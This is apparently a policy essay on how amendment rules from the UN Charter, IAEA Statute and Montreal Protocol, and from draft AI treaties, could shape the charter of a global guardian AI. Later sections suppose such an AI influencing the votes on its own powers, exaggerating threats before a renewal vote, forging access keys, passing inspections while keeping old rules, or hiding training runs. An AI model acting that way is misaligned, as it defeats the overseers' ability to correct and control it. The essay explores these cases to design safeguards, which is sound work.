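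Other researchers have not settled the dispute. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake, Cozza, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) cites six studies that found strict rules reduced amendments and four that found no effect. Scholars also disagree about which constitutions are hard to amend. Across 66 countries, Tsebelis's difficulty scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's, so the two rankings are almost unrelated. Marshfield examined 191 constitutions and found higher amendment rates where states or provinces had a strong role in the process, even though their involvement adds a hurdle.

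The idea of an amendment culture is also open to doubt. Tarabar and Young (2021), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture*, studied up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. Once they accounted for broader cultural traits, such as individualism and discomfort with uncertainty, a country's past amendment rate no longer reliably predicted its present one.

Treaty bodies may still develop habits of this kind. The ozone parties changed their obligations at five of their first eleven regular meetings, so delegates and officials learned how to prepare the next change. The UN has not completed an amendment for 53 years, and hardly anyone now working there has taken part in one. But the ozone parties may have developed the habit because their procedure was easy to use, in which case the rule partly explains their record.

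### Three regimes among thousands of treaties

The UN Charter, the IAEA Statute and the Montreal Protocol are famous treaties, not a random sample. They differ in subject, money, trade measures and membership as well as in their amendment rules, so there are more possible explanations for their amendment records than there are cases. They show that states can accept changes that bind them without ratification, that amendments can pass despite veto powers, and that a change nobody opposes can wait for decades, but not how often any of this would happen elsewhere.

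The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a more representative sample of about 230 agreements at random from the UN's treaty register. They cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos (2009) explains in *The Continent of International Law* that one group of researchers recorded the problems each agreement was meant to solve, while another answered more than 500 questions about its design. Keeping the groups separate made it less likely that a researcher's theory about the problem would bias the description of the rules.

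Most treaties in the sample let their parties respond to change without an amendment. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that 70% have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a state set aside its obligations in certain circumstances. Most also have an end date, including more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. When a treaty expires, the parties can negotiate a new one on different terms. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no end date, escape clause or withdrawal clause. Judged by its text alone, the UN Charter would belong to this group, so UN members depend unusually heavily on amendment and reinterpretation.

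Withdrawal can also push the remaining members to change a treaty. *Treaty Withdrawal and the Development of International Law* compares treaties that a state left, before and after its exit, with treaties that no state left over the same period. Withdrawal sped up reform of the treaty the state had left, because the other members had to keep cooperation going, but it slowed reform of other treaties by damaging relations with that state.

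Koremenos argues that states fit a treaty's rules to the problem they face. In an earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, she found that states use end dates more often when the future is more uncertain. If she is right, differences in how well treaties have worked may reflect the problems they address as well as their rules. Governments gave the ozone regime an adjustment power because they expected the science to change and were willing to act on new findings. They might have refused the same power over a subject that divided them more deeply, or left the treaty when a majority first used the power against them.

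## Amendment clauses in drafts for a global AI authority

The existing drafts for a global AI authority would either restrict AI development or set up an international project to build advanced AI. None would create a guardian AI, but they are the nearest thing to a charter for one because they deal with superintelligence and their drafters had to decide who could change the rules later.

Two of the drafts are linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded. One is a model treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, released by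 four MIRI researchers in November 2025 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely.

A third draft, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), takes the opposite approach. A group of democracies would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

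### Vetoes for every state or for two

Article XIV of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets any party propose an amendment, but the parties formally consider it only if a third of them support doing so. With 190 parties, that would require 64. All 190 would then have to accept the amendment, so every party would have a veto, which the UN Charter gives to only five states.

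An amendment can also pass more quickly if the treaty's Executive Council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days. This is a stricter form of tacit acceptance than the ship-safety convention's, because a single objection would defeat the change for everyone.

The 90-day period could also backfire. Even ten months was too short for several states whose parliaments had to approve the 2024 health amendments. Under the book's treaty, a government in that position would have to choose between bypassing its parliament and defeating the amendment for the whole world. Governments would probably insist on consulting their parliaments before the council made any recommendation, and much of the delay would then come earlier.

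Scher and colleagues give the power to amend to far fewer states. Their Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It could amend the agreement by consensus, and an amendment would take effect as soon as both agreed. The council would have to send the proposed text to all parties with its reasons and expected effects, but the draft sets no waiting period and requires no ratification. Other governments could suggest amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject.

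The permanent members of the Security Council can block amendments but cannot pass them alone, whereas the United States and China could do both. If they agreed, they could quickly widen the obligations of every other party.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for this. The two countries lead the field, so no agreement would work without them, and a small council can respond quickly as the technology changes. Requiring both countries to consent should also protect the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. The researchers want a careful process for major revisions partly because overzealous officials might otherwise impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

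Their commentary adds that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the council's support, which at first means two governments. The researchers expect that the council might admit other powerful states. Each new member would gain its own veto, so a more representative council would find it harder to amend anything. Existing members would decide whom to admit, since a change to the governance structure is itself an amendment.

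### Changing a threshold without an amendment

Scher and colleagues' main limits are a ban on AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and a requirement for approval and monitoring of those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Fixed limits weaken as algorithms improve. By one estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would need 27 times as many today. The agreement would restrict research on algorithms to slow this progress, but Scher and colleagues accept that some of it may be impossible to stop.

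Both MIRI-linked drafts let a technical body change definitions and methods without an amendment, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol use adjustments. In the book's treaty, the technical secretariat needs a majority vote of the Executive Council for such changes. In the 2025 agreement, the Coalition Technical Body can make them, but either the United States or China can veto them.

The 2025 agreement also has an emergency rule. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training limits, the size of the computer clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. For example, if researchers found a much more efficient training method, the head could cut the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ on 1 March. If China approved the change but the United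 States didn't, the old limit would return on 31 March, even if the new method was still dangerous.

Under both drafts, a change to an article's basic purpose needs a full amendment, but a large enough change to a number can defeat that purpose without changing the article's wording. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that raising a computation limit far enough would be equivalent to terminating the agreement. This is a serious gap in the book's treaty, because a council majority might use a new definition to make a change that would otherwise need every party's consent. It matters less in the 2025 agreement, because the same two governments control both procedures.

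An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), went further. It proposed a similar ban, with a conference at least once a year to review the thresholds. The parties would also negotiate to create an agency that could adjust the thresholds, and even lift the ban if it found "compelling evidence" that the agency could build superintelligence safely. The treaty's summary of its 14 articles mentions no amendment procedure. If the full text has none either, the default in treaty law would apply, and an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. The agency could then lift the ban for every party, while a minor amendment to another article might bind only half of them.

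### Voting by investment

Forethought models its proposed organisation, "Intelsat for AGI", on Intelsat, the satellite body that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Member states would vote in proportion to the equity they held. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but the proposal is specific enough to test with arithmetic.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founding members (Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, which mainly means not training very large models without permission. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also buy some of it, but without votes.

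Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These include amendments to the treaty and constraints on the AI's "constitution", the document setting out the values and behaviour its developers train it to follow. The effect of the two-thirds rule depends on whether non-voting equity counts towards the total, which the draft treaty leaves open.

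| Voting in favour | All equity counts | The 23% for sale is left out | Only the founders' equity counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 32.5% | 22.4% |

If all equity counts, nothing can pass without the United States, because all other members together hold 48%. The United States and the eight other founders together hold 67%, just above the two-thirds threshold of 66.7%. If those eight held equal shares and one refused, the combined share would fall to about 65%, and the United States would need support from later members.

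The second column shows the votes if the organisation counted only voting equity and the 23% was either unsold or held entirely by companies. The United States would then hold 52 of 77 votes, enough to amend the treaty alone. The third column also leaves out the 10% for countries in good standing. That equity might carry no votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries can be in good standing without joining. Because the organisation would sell its equity in stages, the United States might be strongest in the early years.

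As a safeguard against this, the main text of the note also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight, however the organisation counted equity. But the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote.

The omission could affect the project's most important protection, which is one of the constraints Forethought suggests for the AI's constitution. It would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. On the reading that ignores non-voting equity, the United States could remove that constraint without any other government's consent.

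The United States might not even need a two-thirds vote to change the limits on other countries. Under the draft, members need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and the organisation can change that figure. The list of major decisions doesn't mention such a change, so a simple majority would probably be enough.

Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join, because the likely alternative is a project that it dominates anyway. It also proposes physical checks that don't depend on votes. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, the organisation would encrypt the trained model and divide it among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could use it. Four founders could then refuse to unlock a model if they had been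 outvoted on changes to its constitution. But half of the computing power would be on American territory, where the government could try to disable the switches.

### Deciding when the rules should end

Both MIRI-linked drafts schedule a review conference three years after the agreement enters into force and every three years after that. Scher and colleagues chose this interval because AI changes quickly, and they say it may need to be shorter. The conference in their draft would assess how the agreement was working, but only the Executive Council could amend the agreement.

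Neither review has to decide whether the restrictions should continue. The 2025 agreement has no end date, though Scher and colleagues suggest, without settling the details, what might justify lifting its limits, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the work of making an AI's goals match what people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Since the council acts by consensus, either superpower could stop the other from lifting the limits too soon, or keep them in place after they had served their purpose.

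Finke studied this gap by examining how eight sets of earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, provide for their own end. None defined a point at which its goal would be achieved and the whole treaty would lapse. Their clauses mostly dealt with states leaving early.

For an agreement that limits the computation used to train AI, Finke proposes judging any condition for relaxing the limit by four criteria, in this order of importance:

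1. Accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
3. Verifiability: whether all parties can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

The order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke then rates seven options.

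| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
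| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, but they show why the choice is difficult. Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have relaxed its limits too early.

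Counting incidents is simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A period without incidents would also be weak evidence, because it would show only that the restricted systems were safe, not that the more powerful ones that followed would be.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years, with its restrictions in force from the start, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the parties did not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes partly from the ozone regime, whose parent treaty committed governments to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits.

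This reverses the default in the 2025 agreement, where the limits continue until both superpowers agree to change them. Under Finke's plan, the limits end unless the parties agree otherwise, which favors any government that wants to resume development. Such a government could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of parties approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely. Finke also warns that AI companies could use the last years before an expected expiry to prepare for a rapid expansion.

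Forethought's draft treaty also sets a deadline, but for replacing the organisation's founding terms, which it calls interim. It requires "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had been developed.

The draft has no rule for a missed deadline. The original Intelsat aimed to replace its interim agreement by 1970, but the permanent one didn't enter into force until 1973. The three-year delay did little harm to satellite communications, but the project's decisions could matter most in the years after AGI. The United States would also negotiate from a stronger position than when it joined, unless the other founders' kill switches still worked.

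### Leaving an AI agreement

The 2025 agreement allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, let the other states confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

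Even after a state left the agreement, the remaining parties could take "Protective Actions" against it if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyberattacks on its data centres to military strikes as a last resort.

A state unhappy with an amendment by the United States and China could leave, since it judges for itself whether its supreme interests are at stake, but it would lose its most useful computers and remain exposed to attack. These terms would be much harder to enforce against either superpower. The withdrawal article does not suspend a departing council member's veto during its year of notice, so that member might be able to block the council's plans for its chips. The researchers mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials would install kill switches in each other's computer clusters, but leave it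 out of the draft.

Finke recommends only four months' notice and no surrender of equipment. Finke considers a rival outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and has begun to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might still be bound by the limit when the rival caught up with them. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied.

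The two proposals differ because they address different dangers. Finke worries that an outside state will overtake the members, and assumes that they have no reliable way to stop it. Withdrawal would let them respond lawfully, and a government with no acceptable exit might cheat. Scher and colleagues fear that one departure would restart the race between members. They would deal with an outside state through sanctions and, if necessary, force, so members would not need to leave to respond. Finke's position is closer to theirs than the notice periods suggest, since he would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

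### What governments have signed

Governments have signed their own AI treaties, but these have much narrower aims. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The convention has not yet entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

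The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026, and it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The convention therefore needed four more ratifications, three of them from member states. Fifteen member states had signed, more than enough to meet that requirement, but after two years none had ratified. Governments this slow to ratify an AI treaty they helped to write are unlikely to ratify its amendments much faster.

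CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The founders included China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan.

The two initiatives that might eventually lead to limits on superintelligence have no treaty text yet, so neither has an amendment clause. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but had published no draft treaty by early December. On 30 November, Britain proposed its "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, and it plans to seek agreement on it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Governments could still decide how to change the rules while they write them.

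## Which features a guardian AI charter could borrow

Four features of the older treaties look useful for a guardian AI's charter: adjustments within fixed bounds, double majorities, a ratification count that doesn't grow, and a review that has a consequence if members fail to hold it. But the UN, the IAEA and the Montreal Protocol rely on governments to carry out what members decide. A guardian would carry out decisions itself and might also influence them.

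### How a guardian differs from a treaty body

A guardian could use a new power within minutes of receiving it, but members would need much longer to take it back. Even an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes effect more than a year after it is proposed. A charter would therefore need a way to suspend a power before members agree on new wording.

The guardian might also influence the people who vote on its mandate, even without trying to. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how a superintelligent system could gradually displace human government simply by doing better on a growing range of problems. The paper contrasts such a system with a Roman dictator, who had only a limited advantage over other citizens and still lived among them. A superintelligence might not be subject to social pressure. A minister who has found the guardian's advice helpful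 many times will probably follow it again when deciding how much power the guardian should have.

Ratification gives some protection against a guardian that deliberately tries to influence the amendment process. If a vote at a single meeting could grant it a new power, the guardian would have to persuade only the delegates. If the change also needed ratification, the guardian would have to persuade legislatures in more than a hundred countries, and people would have years to notice what it was doing. This protection is weaker against an AI than against a human lobbyist, because an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

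Even a lawful amendment would have no effect until engineers changed the system and someone confirmed that its behaviour had changed. Engineers might be able to install an amendment in the agents that *Treaty-Following AI* proposes just by replacing the reference text, but so might anyone who stole their access. If developers had instead trained the charter's limits into the guardian, they would have to retrain and retest it, which could take months.

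The guardian would also have to accept the change. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* considers three ways a superintelligence might stay correctable:

- It might genuinely value accepting correction, but this restates the problem of aligning it.
- Its design might make evasion impossible however clever it was, but nobody has demonstrated this at such a level of ability.
- It might be unable to evade its limits, but then it would hardly be the superintelligence that people were worried about.

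Mistakes in amending the charter may also be permanent. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten a limit at a later meeting if they loosen it too far, but restoring a ban on dangerous training runs would not help if someone had built a hostile superintelligence after members relaxed it. Giving the guardian too much power could also be permanent if the guardian used that power to stop members from taking it back.

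### The case for making a charter hard to change

Human institutions rarely keep the same aims for centuries, partly because the people who run them die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this cause of change. Engineers could store an AI's goals digitally, correct copying errors and restore an earlier version if the goals drifted. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such systems and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same agenda for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions among the developments that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely lasting effects.

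The usual worry about a rigid charter is that a mistake in it could last as long as the institution. An easily amended charter could also become permanent, because a faction that gained control of it could use its first amendment to ban all later ones.

Governments may also want to bind their successors. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two difficulties. A penalty that would deter a government today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, because new people take office or dominance becomes achievable. The founders of a guardian would face both problems. They might sincerely accept limits on the system before it existed, then want to remove those limits once they had a chance of controlling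 it.

Strong entrenchment would also reduce the reward for manipulation, because neither a guardian nor an ambitious government would gain anything by persuading voters to oppose a rule that no vote could change. And countries that had given up their own AI projects in return for limits on the guardian could rely on those limits.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that guarantees binding an AI and its successors conflict with the ability to correct its goals, and that the technology behind these guarantees could lock in bad principles. By contrast, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the founders of the first project to develop AGI should make its governance explicitly interim and leave the permanent arrangements for later, because the project could evolve into a world government.

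*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a paper on AI agents that manage buildings, proposes entrenching a rule when the worst harm from leaving it open to amendment exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay. The harm from leaving a rule open to amendment typically falls on people who are absent from the vote or not yet born.

By this test, drafters should leave a computing threshold adjustable, because improving algorithms could make a fixed number useless within a few years. They should entrench a rule that the guardian may not choose its own overseers, because repealing it could end human oversight for good and it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require breaking it. The test doesn't settle what to do about the guardian's central goals, because leaving them open to capture and locking in a mistake could both do permanent harm.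 Making those goals very hard but still possible for members to amend seems better than banning amendment outright.

### Adjustments within fixed bounds

A charter would list the numbers that members could adjust without ratification, cap how far each could move, and require expert evidence for every change.

Scher and colleagues suggest a source for some of that evidence. Their technical body would test models trained within the permitted range to learn how capable an AI now becomes with a given amount of computation, and whether the thresholds need revising. A guardian that already monitored training runs would be the obvious choice to do this testing, but it would then be supplying the evidence for widening its own powers. Members could require every case for an adjustment to hold up without the guardian's data. But they would then have to disregard the guardian whenever it alone had detected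 a real danger, and detecting such dangers is one of the main reasons to build it.

Finke points out that governments may reject a human expert panel's overall verdict on risk because they weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently or are more or less cautious than the panel. Asking the panel a narrow question, such as how much computation it now takes to reach a certain level of ability, would cause fewer such disputes.

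Some numbers also depend on each other. Scher and colleagues leave clusters of up to 16 H100 processors unmonitored because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach their training limit of 10²⁴ operations. If members cut the limit to 10²³, the same cluster could reach it in 73 days. To restore the two-year margin, they would have to monitor clusters as small as two processors. The charter would have to cap changes to both the training limit and the monitoring threshold, because a cap on the first alone would not stop the guardian from watching much smaller computers.

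### Double majorities in place of vetoes

Suppose a global AI authority has 190 members, of which 40 host most of the world's advanced computing. Amending its charter takes 127 votes, including a majority of the 40 and a majority of the other 150. No single government could block the correction of a mistake, and the 40 could not impose new rules on everyone else.

The authority would have to keep a list of which states belonged to which group. The IAEA's dispute over its regions shows how such a list can delay everything that depends on it, so assigning states by a published formula based on installed computing power would be safer than voting on the list. But the guardian might be the best source of the computing figures, which would give it some influence over which group each state voted in.

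The more serious weakness is that a country able to build a rival system might refuse to join, since the United States and China could both be among the 19 computing states that lost a vote. One compromise would let any three of the ten states with the most computing power block a change together. A single hostile government could not then stop a correction, and a powerful one would need only two allies to protect itself. The United States and China might still insist on the individual vetoes that the MIRI researchers' draft gives them.

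### A fixed ratification count with a deadline

A charter could base its ratification threshold only on the states that were members when an amendment was adopted. The number of ratifications required would then stay fixed as the authority grew, whereas at the IAEA it rises as states join. But 30 ratifications from 45 founders could end up binding 180 members, and founders might even rush controversial amendments through before other states joined.

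A deadline limits this problem. If membership had grown only to 90 after three years, the 30 states would at least be a third of the total. But a deadline would also let 16 of the 45 founders defeat the amendment by doing nothing.

As a partial remedy, the constitution of the International Labour Organization requires members to put each new labour convention before their legislature, or whichever body has the authority to act, within 12 months, or 18 in exceptional cases. Members do not have to approve the convention, and many governments have missed the deadline. A guardian's charter could go further and suspend a government's vote until it had put the amendment to its legislature. Opponents would then have to refuse openly instead of waiting for time to run out.

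### A review with a consequence

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill recommends making the governance of major new institutions explicitly temporary, so that it ends unless someone reauthorises it. This addresses the problem seen in 1955, when UN members approved a review conference but never held it. But New START, the recent treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, shows the danger of letting everything expire at once. It had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. As Finke recounts, the two governments agreed on the extension shortly before the treaty was due to end, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

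When a law expires, officials stop applying it, but a guardian might still be able to use a power that had expired. Even if only its most intrusive powers lapsed, the member states would have to remove its ability to use them. For example, its access to private computer networks could depend on digital keys that stopped working on the review date, and the states would issue new ones only after a vote. This would fail if the guardian could forge the keys or find another way in, and a system built to stop cyberattacks might be very good at both.

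A known date also lets people plan how to influence the renewal decision. Finke expects interested groups to concentrate on this as an agreement nears its end. A company might hide accidents until after the vote. A guardian might report more threats than usual in the preceding months, and members would struggle to tell whether it was exaggerating or the threats had increased.

### Two changes under three procedures

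Suppose the guardian already stops training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and some members want to lower the limit to 10²³. Others want to widen its power to use force. It may now only disable computers remotely, but their amendment would let it destroy data centres even if people inside might die. The table applies the rules of the three treaties to an authority with 190 members, all of them voting. The times are measured from adoption and come from each treaty's own record.

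| | UN Charter rules, either change | IAEA rules, either change | Montreal rules, lower limit | Montreal rules, more force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Any member | Any member | Any member | Any member |
| Who can block | Any permanent member, or any 64 members | Any 64 members | Any 64 members, or half of either group | Any 64 members at adoption |
| How long it takes | 20 to 30 months | 1 to 5 years, or far longer | 7 to 10 months | 19 to 27 months |
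| Who is bound | Every member | Every member, with a right to leave | Every member | Only members that ratify |

Under the UN and IAEA rules, changing a limit on computation would require the same procedure as letting a machine kill people. That procedure is too slow for changing the limit. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, they will cancel out a tenfold cut in the limit after about 25 months. An amendment that took that long to take effect would only restore the protection members had on the day they adopted it. If it took five years, the new limit would be about 24 times too high to restore that protection. An adjustment that took effect in eight months would still have the effect of almost a fivefold cut.

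Delay is easier to defend when countries are deciding whether a machine may kill, because legislatures should have time to consider that. But under the Montreal rules, the wider power would apply only in countries that ratified it, and a government hiding a dangerous project would not ratify. Under the UN rules, it would apply to every member, but each permanent member could refuse to ratify any version that didn't exempt its own data centres.

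### When is a change a tightening?

A rule that makes it easier to narrow the guardian's powers than to widen them would be hard to apply, because lowering the computing limit both tightens control over AI developers and widens the guardian's power to stop them. Raising the limit narrows the guardian's power but may expose everyone to a more dangerous AI.

People can also disagree about whether a change loosens anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes national rules that apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Governments intended this threshold to rise over time so that it would catch only a small number of the most advanced systems, which makes raising it routine maintenance. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from reaching a dangerous level of ability, so their threshold may have to fall to give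 the same protection. In that case, leaving it unchanged would loosen the limit without a vote.

Some amendments can reduce the harm a guardian might do in one way and increase it in another. Suppose an amendment replaces the guardian's power to bomb data centres with a power to sabotage them electronically. Each attack would do less damage, but the guardian might attack far more often.

Members could reuse the hypothetical cases that track the guardian's interpretations to compare its answers under the old and new texts, instead of arguing over the wording. Suppose that in 500 cases, the sabotage amendment makes the guardian hold back in 5 where it would previously have acted, and act in 15 where it would have held back. The amendment both narrows and widens the guardian's powers, so it would have to pass the higher hurdle. This comparison would settle many disputes, but only if the cases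 covered the situations that later arose.

The comparison would not reveal a limit that loosens because no one lowers it as algorithms improve. To prevent this, the charter could lower the computing limit automatically each year to match measured progress in algorithms, and require a vote to stop the reduction. Whoever measured that progress would then hold much of the power over the limit.

Making the guardian's powers easier to narrow is also risky when even a short gap in protection matters. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train. If a simple majority could lift the training ban for six months, a developer might finish a forbidden model before members restored the ban. Suspending the guardian's power to use force is less risky because its other defences would continue. It makes sense to let a minority suspend that power quickly but require broad agreement to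 relax the training ban.

### A combined design

The following design is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses the 190 members and two groups described above.

| | Adjusting a listed number | Widening a power |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The expert panel or any 10 members | Any 40 members |
| Evidence | Must hold up without the guardian's data | The same, plus published results for the test cases |
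| Notice | 30 days | Six months |
| Vote | Two-thirds, with a majority of each group | The same |
| Ratification | None | 127 of the members at adoption, with a majority of each group, within three years |
| Limit | A threefold change in any year | Lapses unless members renew it at a review every five years |
| Start | After inspectors from both groups have checked the system | The same |

In an emergency, the panel could exceed the threefold cap for 30 days. Any 64 members could suspend a power to use force for 60 days, but only once a year, so that the suspension could not become a permanent veto. The authority would publish every version of the charter. *Living constitutions* (2026), a paper on the documents that guide AI models, recommends making changes openly, dividing the document into sections that can be updated separately, and citing a source to justify each provision. Those practices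 would help inspectors see what had changed, although retraining a guardian on one section might also alter how it applied the others.

#### Lowering the computing limit

The panel proposes a cut from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³. Any 64 members, or any 20 of the computing states, could block it. If inspectors needed two months to check the system, the change could take effect about three months after the proposal, and it would bind everyone.

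But the cap allows only a threefold cut, to about 3.3 × 10²³. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, the largest permitted cuts only keep pace with them, so members never get the stricter limit they wanted. A sudden advance could exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. After another advance of that size, the largest ordinary adjustment would leave the limit 2.4 times too high for the rest of the year.

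The emergency rule could close this gap for 30 days. After that, members would need a full amendment, which could take three years. A looser cap would solve the problem, but it would also let members bring far smaller computers under the guardian's control without any legislature's approval.

#### Widening the power to use force

Forty members propose the amendment that would let the guardian destroy data centres. Opponents would need 64 members or 20 computing states to defeat it, whether in the vote or by withholding ratification. The amendment could take three and a half years or more from proposal to come into force, and would then bind every member, including those that voted against it.

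The charter could borrow safeguards from the article on force in Scher and colleagues' draft. A state that uses force must keep it proportionate to the threat and publish a statement identifying the target and the conditions for stopping. The Executive Council reviews each action for compliance. That review may come only after the attack, so a guardian would need another check before it acted, such as the consent of officials from both groups of members.

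The design's main flaw here is that the danger could arrive before the ratifications. Members could ratify the power in advance, keep it dormant and vote to activate it for 60 days at a time. But the real decision would then be one vote during a crisis, perhaps on evidence that only the guardian had. Members might act too late if they insisted on independent evidence, but if they waived that rule, the guardian could obtain the power by describing a threat that nobody else could check.

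#### Checking that the change has worked

Both changes end with people inspecting a system more intelligent than they are. A guardian could pass every test and still follow its old rules, in which case the votes and ratifications would have changed only the charter's text.

Members could reduce this risk by enforcing some limits outside the guardian. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* separates the machinery that enforces the rules from the agents they bind. Human officers could likewise keep control of the weapons and release them only when the current charter allowed it. Engineers could update and inspect that arrangement without understanding the guardian's reasoning. The computing limit would be much harder to enforce this way, because a guardian that disagreed with a lower limit could fail to report the training runs it was supposed to stop.
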